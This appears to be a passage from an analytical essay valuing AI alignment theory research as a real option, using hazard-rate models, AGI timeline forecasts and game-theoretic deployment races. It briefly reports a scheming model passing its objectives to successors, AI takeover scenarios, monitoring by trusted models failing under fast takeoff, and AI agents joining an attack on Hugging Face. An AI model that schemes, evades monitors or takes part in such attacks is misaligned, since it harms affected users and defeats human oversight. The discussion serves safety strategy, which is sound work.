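An option's value also depends on whose benefits count towards V. *A Model of R&D Valuation and the Design of Research Incentives* (Hsu and Schwartz, 2003) examines this with a model of vaccine development. In its first example, a company spends about $50 million over two and a half years finding a compound, then about $100 million over four years on clinical trials. At the outset, the company expects the vaccine to protect 75 percent of recipients, and buyers will not pay for one that protects fewer than 70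 percent. The company can stop after the first phase, and it does so in 53 percent of the simulated histories. Because the company drops the weaker candidates, the vaccines that reach the market protect 84 percent of recipients on average, and the project is worth $2.2 million.

Hsu and Schwartz then reduced demand to represent a disease of poor countries. The science was the same and the need was presumably at least as great, but the project now made a large loss, even with a patent lasting 1,000 years. Extra years of monopoly add little revenue when buyers have so little money, especially since the company heavily discounts revenue from the distant future.

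They next compared ways for a sponsor to pay for the missing demand. The table shows four, each with an expected cost to the sponsor of $80 million.

| Subsidy | Chance of a successful vaccine | Cost per person successfully vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Grant paid in advance | 3.5% | $10.38 |
| 96.5% of research costs, paid as they arise | 54.8% | $2.35 |
| Promise to buy the vaccine, at a price that rises with its efficacy | 42.5% | $0.57 |
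| The same kind of promise, plus 90% of research costs | 46.6% | $0.56 |

The advance grant does badly because the company keeps the money whether or not it continues. When the company reaches the clinical trials, it faces their full cost and the same poor market, so it continues only if the vaccine is exceptionally promising.

Hsu and Schwartz prefer the promises to buy, mainly because the sponsor can then require the company to supply many more doses than a monopolist would. That advantage disappears for a published theorem, which everyone can use without a supplier. The chance of success then matters more, and by that measure sharing costs as they arise is best. A sponsor of alignment theory would also struggle to write a promise to buy, because the promise would need a test of success as clear as 70 percent efficacy.

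The model assumes that the company spends the subsidy on the vaccine, and Hsu and Schwartz expect that grants and cost-sharing would look worse without this assumption. A company that pays only 3.5 percent of its costs also has little reason to stop, which is the weakness Adner and Levinthal found in open-ended research. The model's advance grant is harsher than most grants to theorists, who may continue out of interest and can apply for more money.

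### Messenger RNA vaccines

Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, drew on decades of research done before COVID-19 created a sudden need for them. Biologists identified mRNA in 1961. In 1990 a team at the University of Wisconsin injected it into the muscles of mice, and the muscle cells made the proteins it encoded. But injected mRNA provoked inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that changing one of its chemical building blocks greatly reduced this reaction. Other researchers developed the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, and a group studying an earlier coronavirus, MERS, learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs.

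Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine that December. This took only eleven months because the other science and technology the vaccine needed already existed. If the virus had appeared in 2000, money alone would probably not have produced such a vaccine in a year, because nobody yet knew how to control the inflammation that injected mRNA causes.

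Discounted at 3 percent a year over 30 years, the vaccine would have been worth 0.41V to a funder in 1990 under the baseline formula. That discount would have been tolerable for something so valuable, if the funder had known V. The formula fits the pandemic itself much less well. By the summer of 2020, another year's delay would have reduced the vaccine's value by far more than 3 percent, because many of the people it protected would have caught the virus in the meantime. A late vaccine would still have been useful against later waves, and the method could have been used against other diseases.

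The case was also chosen because it succeeded. Plenty of the biology that looked equally promising in 1990 has never met a need as large as a pandemic, and a fair estimate of the return would have to include the cost of that work.

### Where alignment theory differs

Like other results in basic science, a theorem about training AI systems through debate will still be true in 30 years. It may become less useful, though, because a guarantee about one training method may not apply to whatever replaces it. Results that assume little about how a system works, as in much of agent foundations, should stay useful for longer, but they are also the furthest from anything a developer could use now.

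Some lines of work could also have unplanned uses. Singular learning theory belongs to statistics, and the study of debate belongs to computational complexity, so researchers in those larger fields may use the results for their own purposes. These gains would seldom justify the spending on their own, since a funder who wanted better statistics could pay for it directly.

The measured lags transfer less well to alignment theory. A drug company must run clinical trials before it can sell a product based on a new finding, and a metals firm may have to build a plant. An AI developer might be able to change its training methods within months, so the seven years that Mansfield found between the last finding and first use could be much too long. But most alignment theory has not yet produced that last finding, and most of its maturity lag falls before that point, in a period his survey did not measure.

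The most doubtful assumption is that a late result loses value only through discounting. Under the formula, a theorem that arrives in ten years is worth 0.74V, but if it is needed by year eight, it may be worth nothing for the systems it was meant to make safe.

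## A deadline of unknown date

Let T be the number of years until the need date, and let L again be the maturity lag. A longer lag only postpones the benefit if there is no deadline, but with a deadline the research is useful only if T exceeds L, so its value depends on how likely that is. The formulas and figures below are original calculations unless credited to a named source.

### The chance of being in time

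The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, λ. Each year the need date has the same chance of arriving, given that it has not arrived yet. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that a result is in use in time is

P(T > L) = e^(−λL)

For a project with a ten-year lag, this gives:

| Mean need date | Hazard rate (λ) | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.20 | 0.14 |
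| 15 years | 0.067 | 0.51 |
| 40 years | 0.025 | 0.78 |

The mean is later than the median because a few very late dates raise it. With a mean of 15 years, the need date has an even chance of arriving within about ten and a half years. Forecasters usually quote medians, so their figures need converting to means before they go into the formula.

Schwartz used a constant hazard in his drug model, where outside events ended about half of all projects over ten years. A constant hazard that puts the need date 15 years away on average would end almost the same share of projects over that period.

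Nobody knows in advance how long a proof will take, so L is uncertain too. Suppose that, in each year of work, researchers have a constant chance μ of finding the result, and that developers then need a further A years to adopt it. The chance of being in time becomes

e^(−λA) · μ/(μ + λ)

The fraction is the chance that the researchers finish before the need date, and the exponential is the chance that the need date then doesn't arrive during adoption. If research takes eight years on average and adoption takes two, the chance of both is 0.26, 0.57 and 0.79 for the three mean need dates in the table. All three are higher than before, though the average lag is still ten years, because finishing the research early raises the chance by more than finishing equally late lowers it.

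With a mean need date of five years, cutting the adoption lag by one year raises the chance of success from 0.26 to 0.31, while cutting the average research time by one year raises it to 0.28. Most successes are cases where the proof arrives early, and a shorter average research time saves little in those cases, but every success has to go through adoption. A funder who expects the need date soon might therefore do better to pay engineers to prepare for a result than to hire another theorist.

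*Real Options With Uncertain Maturity and Competition* (Miltersen and Schwartz, 2007) derives simple formulas for the value of research and development (R&D) with an uncertain completion date. In its model, the owner pays continuing costs until the project is complete, can abandon it at any time, and on completion decides whether to make a fixed final investment, which corresponds to the cost of adopting a theorem. But "maturity" in the title means the project's completion date, not an outside deadline after which finishing is useless.

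Miltersen and Schwartz's model of competition is closer to a need date. Two owners invest at the same time, and only one can obtain the rights to the outcome. If each has a constant chance per year of finishing, the first owner wins with probability μ/(μ + λ), where μ is that owner's rate and λ is now the rival's. The comparison fails when a competitor can be discouraged, because each owner's decision to abandon in the model depends on the other's, whereas AI developers will not give up because a theorist is making good progress.

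### Why uncertainty can help or hurt

Uncertainty about the need date can give a slow project a chance of being in time. A ten-year project would be worthless if the need date were known to be exactly eight years away, but it has a 0.29 chance of being in time if the date is exponentially distributed with a mean of eight years. Uncertainty lowers the chance when the expected date is comfortably late. The same project would certainly be in time if the need date were known to be 15 years away, but it has only a 0.51 chance if the date is exponentially distributed with a mean of 15 years.

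A funder who plans around a single date will therefore reject every project that would finish after it, although some of them would have been in time. The funder will also wrongly assume that every project finishing before that date will be in time.

*Now Or Never* (Rötzer, 2015) adds a known deadline to Pindyck's model of uncertain cost. The firm receives a fixed payoff if it finishes by the deadline and nothing otherwise. Waiting loses value as the deadline approaches because fewer opportunities to begin remain. When the cost is certain, the firm should work on the project only if the remaining cost is worth paying and it can spend that amount before the deadline. A team that can spend $2 million a year and has three years left can't finish a project that needs more than $6 million.

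Rötzer found that when the cost is uncertain, under certain conditions the firm becomes more willing to invest as the deadline approaches. This can be rational, even though it resembles the sunk cost fallacy. A firm with years left can pay a small maintenance cost and wait to see whether its estimate of the remaining work falls. Near the deadline, it has to keep investing or give up.

A constant hazard produces no such last effort, because the expected time to the deadline never shrinks. If the need date is expected in 15 years and ten years pass without it, the expected wait is still 15 years. If a funder waits a year and the need date has not arrived, the choice is the same as before. So unless the cost or value of the research changes, it is better to start a worthwhile project now than to delay it.

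### Why very long timelines also lower the value

The chance of being in time keeps rising as timelines lengthen, but the value of the research does not. A theorem about advanced AI brings its main benefit when that AI exists, at date T, and not when the researchers finish. If a solution is worth V at that date and the discount rate is r, the research is worth

V · λ/(λ + r) · e^(−(λ + r)L)

today, before its cost and the chance that it fails. The table uses a discount rate of 3 percent and a ten-year lag.

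| Mean need date | Chance of being in time | Present value, as a share of V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 15 years | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 24 years | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 40 years | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 100 years | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The value peaks when the mean need date is about 24 years away. A shorter mean makes the result more likely to come too late, while a longer one delays the benefit, so it is discounted more. At the peak, the research is worth 0.28V, compared with 0.74V for a ten-year project in ordinary science without a deadline. The peak moves to 37 years if the discount rate r is 1 percent and to 18 years if it is 7 percent. A funder who gives future people's welfare full weight would set r to zero, and the value would then keep rising as timelines lengthened.

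The curve is nearly flat in the middle. At 3 percent, the value is almost the same whether the mean is 15 years or 40, but a mean of five years cuts it by two thirds. The funder therefore mainly needs to know how much weight to give short timelines.

Starting late also loses more value when there is a deadline. In the ordinary case, a year's delay removed about 3 percent of the value. With a deadline, it removes about 9 percent if the mean need date is 15 years away, and about 21 percent if it is five.

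### What forecasters are predicting

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, distinguishes the date when a capability first exists, the date when products and workplaces use it, and the date when it measurably changes society. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

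80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, but still much earlier than in 2020. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that forecasting sites need checkable criteria for AGI, which tend to set a lower bar than other definitions.

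The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a slower forecast from an expert panel. It defines the milestone as a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

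Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, prefers an event closer to the need date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he forecast when AI would be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and his 80 percent interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He argued that experts disagree so much that nobody should hold narrow timelines, whether short or long. That July, he told Robert Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that his median was still 2038 and called the event "the deadline for alignment".

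Ord also described a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent proponent of short timelines, of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he gave a 24 percent chance that such AI would arrive only after January 2037.

The table treats the date of each forecast event as the need date. The last column comes from the published percentages and assumes a constant hazard between them where necessary.

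| Forecast | Event | Median | Chance that a ten-year project started in 2026 is in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 0.24 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | AGI, by the site's criteria | 2033 | 0.37 |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 0.57 |
| Experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Above 0.8 |

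A broad distribution helps slow research. A constant hazard with the same median as Kokotajlo's distribution would give the project a chance of 0.18 instead of 0.24. For Ord's distribution, a constant hazard is fairly accurate at ten years, where it gives 0.56. It is inaccurate at other horizons because his percentages imply a hazard of roughly 3.5 percent a year at first, nearly 7 percent between years five and twelve, and less than 2 percent a year on average after that.

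Ord saw about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so he concluded that a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. In the interview with Wiblin, he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but said that an advantage of 10 or 100 times over the alternatives would easily outweigh the loss. By the same reasoning, to match an equally costly project that is sure to be in time, a ten-year theory project with a 0.57 chance of being in time has to be worth 1.8 times as much if it is. With a 0.14 chance, it has to be worth seven times as much.

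Ord lists foundational research among the kinds of slow work that can produce large gains. But his examples of very large gains include an organisation and a research field that grew by attracting people. A theorem alone doesn't attract people, though a new branch of theory might.

### The forecasts of November 2026

All the forecasts in the table predate METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, had unusual access to the AI company Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The update also reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

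Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Only three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had hardly changed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects other revisions, including one by alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12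 months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have updated too quickly. METR measured only the automation of AI research, and he points out that people with long timelines usually doubt the step from there to superintelligence. They argue that a superhuman AI researcher may still lack data from fields outside AI research. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

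Recent forecasting records favour the faster side, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and AI experts underestimated it, though by less than superforecasters. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That is a good reason to doubt the panel's later dates, but it does not settle Tadepalli's question about what happens after AI research is automated.

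### What a funder learns if nothing happens

This disagreement is hard to represent with one hazard rate. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that automated research leads quickly to dangerous systems, with a mean need date of two years, and that some bottleneck delays it, with a mean of 30. A ten-year project has a 0.01 chance of being in time in the fast case and 0.72 in the slow case, so its average chance is 0.36 and almost all of its value comes from the slow case. Averaging the dates first would give a mean of 16 years and a chance of 0.54, which is much too high.

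Unlike with a constant hazard, waiting has some value here. If three years pass without the need date arriving, the funder should raise the probability of the slow case from 50 to 80 percent, and a ten-year project started then has a 0.58 chance of being in time. If the funder plans to wait three years and start only if the need date has not arrived, the chance of having the result in time is 0.32, compared with 0.36 for starting now. In exchange, there is a 44 percent chance that the need date arrives during the wait and the funder never pays for the project.

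Whether to start now or wait depends on the project's cost. If the result is worth $30 million, the project is sure to succeed and the funder doesn't discount, starting at once is best when the project costs less than about $2.5 million. Waiting is better between $2.5 million and $17 million, and above that the project is never worth starting. Short timelines can therefore favour starting cheap theory projects now and delaying expensive ones.

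Ord, in Forethought, rejects waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because he thinks it probably won't until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be possible. That is a strong objection to postponing an evacuation plan, which is needed most if the disaster comes early, but a weaker one to postponing a ten-year project that could not have helped in the early case. The example also leaves out that the few researchers who can do the work could move to other fields during the three years, leaving the funder with no project to start.

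### Why an AGI date need not be the need date

Each of these forecasts gives a date for the arrival of a kind of AI, but the option expires when a solution has to be in use, which could be earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity or biology, may appear before AGI, however AGI is defined, and can matter before anyone widely deploys the systems that have them.

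The automation of AI research may set the earliest deadline. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said that a scheming model that helped design its successor could pass on its own objectives, so one misaligned system might compromise a whole line of later ones. If so, alignment methods have to be in place when AI begins to design its successors with little human checking, perhaps well before it can do every white-collar job. Tadepalli's doubts about superintelligence are then less reassuring than they seem, because many of them concern events after that point.

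The need date could also come after AGI. Factories took decades to become more productive after they adopted electricity, though software spreads much faster. Ord adds that a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate, without the experience and relationships that senior jobs require. He says gaining them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This would delay the effect on the economy, but it would delay the need for alignment only if a system without that experience could not yet do great harm.

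Defenders of mathematical safety research argue that theory could come too late for the first human-level systems and still be in time for their successors. If they are right, there may be more than one need date, and the calculations above would undervalue the research because they assume a single date. But the calculations also count every late need date as a success for the project, so they overvalue it if the theorem turns out not to be needed.

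### How a pause would extend the option

A developer that has built AGI can wait before deploying it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats the launch date as the time until AGI is technically deployable plus a deliberate pause. If the launch is the need date, and λ now describes the arrival of AGI, then a pause of P years gives a project with a longer lag a chance of

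e^(−λ(L − P))

For a ten-year project, a two-year pause raises the chance of finishing before AGI from 0.14 to 0.20 if AGI is five years away on average, from 0.51 to 0.59 if it is 15, and from 0.78 to 0.82 if it is 40. The proportional gain is greatest under short timelines. But the funder has to be confident that the pause will happen, and competition may prevent it. If there is an even chance of a pause, the expected gains are half as large.

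Bostrom argues that safety research would go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pace before AGI, and a long period of slow, fundamental work. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to pause for a few months or a few years. When the decision-maker can also choose the speed of development, it is often best to reach AGI sooner and then pause, which would leave less time for theory beforehand.

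Waiting is costly in his model because people keep dying of other causes, about 170,000 of them a day, whom a successful superintelligence might have saved. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. The pause then depends mainly on two risks, that of dying before the launch and that of dying because the launch goes wrong. In a simplified version that counts nothing else, a pause of P years that cuts the risk of catastrophe from p to q is worthwhile if

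e^(−P/40) · (1 − q) > 1 − p

Suppose a nearly finished theorem would reduce the risk from 20 to 15 percent. The pause is then worthwhile if it lasts less than about 2.4 years. If the theorem would reduce the risk to 10 percent, the limit is about 4.7 years. The prospect of a good enough theoretical result can therefore extend the life of the option, because it gives the developer a reason to wait. This works only if people can foresee the result, and few would delay AGI for a research programme that was still looking for its first theorem.

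Bostrom finds that moderately slow safety progress justifies the longest pauses. Very fast progress favours a short wait because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress also does because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

He also considers a developer that tests the system as safety work advances and decides after each test whether to launch. Under the best policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. The tests in his model separate terrible systems from apparently acceptable ones, but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Heuristic arguments might help with this if they could estimate the probability of rare failures. They would then be valuable during a pause partly because they would help the developer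 decide when to end it.

These limits depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that someone who counts all possible future people may favour very long delays if they reduce the risk of extinction. To them, a ten-year pause could be well worthwhile, and even a theory programme that had barely begun when AGI arrived might produce results in time.

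Bostrom and Ord both acknowledge that a pause could also backfire. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord mentions a public backlash, computing power that accumulates during the pause, and many developers just below the permitted level, ready to race when the pause ends. He would still prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, lasting until society found a compelling case for lifting it, to a pause after which development resumes automatically. Under a moratorium that held, alignment theory would have no fixed expiry date, and a theorem might become part of the case for lifting the moratorium.

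## Whether a theoretical result would be needed and used

Even if a long pause gave theorists all the time they need, their result could be worth nothing if developers' own methods were good enough or if no developer used the theorem. The numerical examples below are invented unless credited to a source.

### What the option pays

Let p be the risk of catastrophe with fallback methods, q the risk with the theoretical result, and W the value of avoiding the catastrophe. The value of having the solution, V, is then (p − q)W. With K as the cost of adopting the result, the option pays

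(p − q)W − K

if a developer adopts it, and zero if none does. Suppose W is $1,000 billion, K is $10 billion and the result cuts the risk from 20 to 15 percent. V is $50 billion, so the option pays $40 billion. If better testing would have brought the risk down to 15 percent anyway, V is zero and adopting the theorem would waste $10 billion.

The holder of a share option decides whether to exercise it. With alignment theory, a developer rather than the funder decides whether to use the result, and the developer's costs and benefits differ from society's.

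Before the research begins, a funder has to multiply the payoff by three probabilities: that fallback methods are inadequate, that a result exists in time if they are, and that someone with power over the AI system then uses it. If each probability is one half, the chance that all three conditions hold is one in eight, so the $40 billion payoff has an expected value of $5 billion. The funder has to estimate the second and third probabilities for cases where fallback methods are inadequate, which may be unusual.

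### An option on things going worse than expected

The 2024 grant to PIBBSS was meant to help if alignment proved harder than the funder expected or AGI came later. He thought alignment could be harder for several reasons. Relying on AI systems just good enough to take over alignment research might not work. Two other risks might be more likely than he thought: an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its alignment does not. He preferred a mixture of basic and applied work for the field as a whole, and saw PIBBSS as filling a gap that other institutions had left.

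A critic doubted that such options would prove useful. He thought that a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, would make alignment much easier, and that all the prominent approaches relied on a slow takeoff. He therefore expected developers to continue with those approaches even if good agent foundations research existed. In a slow takeoff, the easier methods would probably work and nobody would need the theory, while in a fast one, developers would already have committed to methods that fail. He thought this could change if researchers found evidence of a fast takeoff strong enough to make developers pause or change plans, or if a theoretical method were so good that developers preferred it even in a slow takeoff, but he considered both unlikely.

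The funder replied that takeoff speed mattered less to him than other questions, such as the time left before AGI. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In one, AI progress stalls and researchers have time to design highly reliable agents. In the other, developers build AI systems that can do alignment research, and governments impose a moratorium on superintelligence. The systems then work on alignment while human supervisors use existing theory to judge their output.

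The critic found the second situation more persuasive, but objected that a moratorium would suddenly provide much more time, so researchers could put off slow projects until they knew they had it. This value of waiting depends on how long the moratorium lasts. If it lasts five years and the theory takes ten, researchers who wait for it to begin will finish five years after it ends, while those who started five years before it began will finish just as it ends.

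The exchange leaves the option argument weaker than the grant suggested. An intelligence explosion would increase the need for theory but leave less time to finish it. A stall in AI progress would provide the time, but developers could also use it to improve their fallback methods.

### When need and time pull apart

In the previous section's fast case, the need date is two years away on average, and in its slow case it is 30 years away. If both cases are equally likely, a ten-year project has a 0.36 chance of being in time, nearly all of it from the slow case. Suppose the probability that fallback methods are inadequate is 0.8 in the fast case and 0.2 in the slow one, which averages 0.5. Multiplying the two averages gives a 0.18 chance that developers need the result and it is in time. The correct figure is 0.07, because the theory is usually late in the fast case, where developers are most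 likely to need it.

Adoption may also depend on the case. The next table adds a probability of adoption, which is 0.6 in one case and 0.2 in the other, for an average of 0.4. The three averages are the same in every cell, and their product is 0.07.

| Chance that all three conditions hold | Adoption likelier in the slow case | Adoption likelier in the fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback methods fall short mostly in the fast case | 0.04 | 0.02 |
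| Fallback methods fall short mostly in the slow case | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The top row seems more plausible. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because society will have invested more in safety and takeoff will probably be slower. Many safety methods use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones, which works less well when capabilities rise quickly. The main counterargument is that today's systems may be unusually safe, since they learn from human text and so gain a deep understanding of human values. Short timelines make it more likely that superintelligence will come from this kind of system. If a more dangerous kind replaces it later, slow theory could be worth more than the averages imply.

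Choosing between the columns is harder. Developers in a hurry have little time to adopt anything new. But Forethought points out that the AI safety community now has close ties to the leading companies, so those companies are more likely to take up its methods if AI arrives soon. On longer timelines, a government may run the leading project, or the lead may pass to China. A theorist who takes 15 years to get a result may have to persuade people nobody in the field knows yet.

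### What avoiding takeover would be worth in 2027, 2035 or 2045

W may also depend on the date. Forethought considered three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. To get each estimate, they multiplied the chances of avoiding other failures, such as a handful of people seizing control, a catastrophic war or pandemic, or bad values becoming permanent.

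| Value of the future if there is no AI takeover (best case = 1) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both put the highest value on preventing a takeover in 2035. The 2027 scenario scores lower mainly because a sudden takeoff makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and the 2045 scenario because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. On these figures, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29 to 54 percent more than in 2027, and 58 to 93 percent more than in 2045.

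Forethought calls the note rough and has little confidence in the numbers. Several are guesses that the contributors could not fully explain, and they said they could easily have ranked 2027 first on a different day. (Mia's published percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14.) Their more durable point is that preventing a takeover is worth less if something else is likely to ruin the future anyway.

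They concluded that experienced people who can start work at once probably have the most influence on takeover risk if timelines are short, while funders should look to scenarios closer to 2035, when there will have been time to spend large sums well. A ten-year theory project fits neither recommendation. If it starts now and the need date is when AI research is automated, it would finish far too late for the 2027 scenario and about a year too late for the 2035 one. It would be in time only for the 2045 scenario, where both contributors put the lowest value on success and the field probably has the least influence over developers. Cutting the project from ten years to eight would let it finish in time for the 2035 scenario.

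### Why a developer might deploy at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the option game in which developers choose when to launch AGI, explains why they might not wait for a theorem. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan considers two players, and the game ends when one of them deploys. The leader pays a cost of I to deploy. With probability π the system is aligned and worth A (Tan writes V), of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are

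Leader: (1 − S)πA − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπA − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it disappears when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

A > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

However large D is, it has no effect on this threshold.

Suppose S = 0, π = 0.5, A = 100, D = 200 and I = 10. The leader expects to lose 60 and the follower 100, so leading is rational. A player with no rival would deploy only if A were above 220, but a player who expects the rival to deploy will do so once A is above 20. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If D doubles, the upper threshold rises to 420 and the lower one stays at 20, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without delaying either player. With D at 200, someone who counted both players' losses would wait until A reached 420.

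This result depends on what each player expects the other to do. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than losing 60 or 100, so two players who could trust each other to wait would have no reason to deploy. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate because he is modelling a race already under way. He acknowledges that an earlier model from RAND allows stable cooperation before a race begins. He also expects reliable monitoring to help as long as it shows that the rival cannot yet deploy. Once both are close to deploying, the same information could prompt a rush to deploy.

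In the model, a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", raises the players' estimate of D, but this leaves the decision to lead unchanged. It can speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer. A player who puts its own chance of alignment at 0.5 and the rival's at 0.4 gains a further 0.1 × D by going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". He thinks a warning shot would make developers more careful, as many people hope, only if it was severe enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to impose liability.

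Events in 2026 are weakly consistent with this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents took part even though their output described the attack as unintended. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the attack was a mild test of the theory because nobody died in it.

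### When the buyer of the option does not decide on exercise

The cancellation of D concerns when a developer deploys, and a developer also has to choose its methods. Suppose a theorem would raise the chance of alignment from 0.5 to 0.8. A player that is about to lead would improve its own expected payoff by

0.3 × (100 + 200) = 90

by using it, before the cost of adoption. D does not cancel here, because adopting the theorem changes the probability of catastrophe. If a warning shot doubles D, the gain rises to 150. This calculation extends Tan's model. It suggests that an accident could make developers more willing to adopt a theoretical result even if it did not persuade them to slow down.

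Adoption takes time, though, and a rival may deploy with fallback methods in the meantime. If we ignore the adoption cost, the developer should still adopt the theorem when the chance of losing the lead is below 69 percent. If the developer gives no weight to D, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger, that limit falls to 43 percent. A theorem that developers can apply in a few weeks is therefore much more likely to be used than one that requires retraining a model from scratch.

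The developer also counts only its own losses. Adopting the theorem is worth 0.3 × (100 + 400) = 150 to both players together. If adoption costs 120, society would gain 30, but the developer would lose 30 and refuse, so the option has no payoff. If further research cut the adoption cost to 80, the developer would accept and society would gain 70. So reducing the cost of a known method, as several open problems in debate aim to do, can be worth more than proving a stronger guarantee that nobody will pay to use.

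Better theory could also hasten deployment. A theorem that raises π from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the threshold at which a player wants to lead from 20 to 12.5. If A is 100, someone would deploy either way, and the theorem cuts the players' combined expected loss from 160 to 10. But if A is 15, the theorem causes a deployment that would not yet have happened, with an expected loss of 78. A funder who thinks developers are already determined to deploy can mostly ignore this danger, but it matters more if doubts about safety are holding developers back.

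Tan proposes an extra penalty for the leader that the follower does not share, so it does not cancel out. The penalty has to be 2D, twice the loss a catastrophe would cause each player, to delay deployment until it is worthwhile for both together. He accepts that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but argues that smaller penalties would still help. Since nobody could collect after an extinction, the developer would deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. In his formula, however, the leader pays only if the system is misaligned.

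In the example, a penalty of 100 raises the threshold for deploying with fallback methods from 20 to 120. With the theorem, the threshold is 37.5. At a value of 100, a developer would therefore deploy only with the theorem, so there would be demand for it. Deployment would still be slightly too early for society, which should wait until A reaches 112.5. A certificate could have the same effect if inspectors would accept a theoretical argument as evidence. However, Tan warns that a developer might willingly forfeit its deposit to win total dominance. He therefore also suggests "windfall clauses", under which the winner shares the gains. An equal split would remove the incentive to go first.

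### Safety research at racing speed

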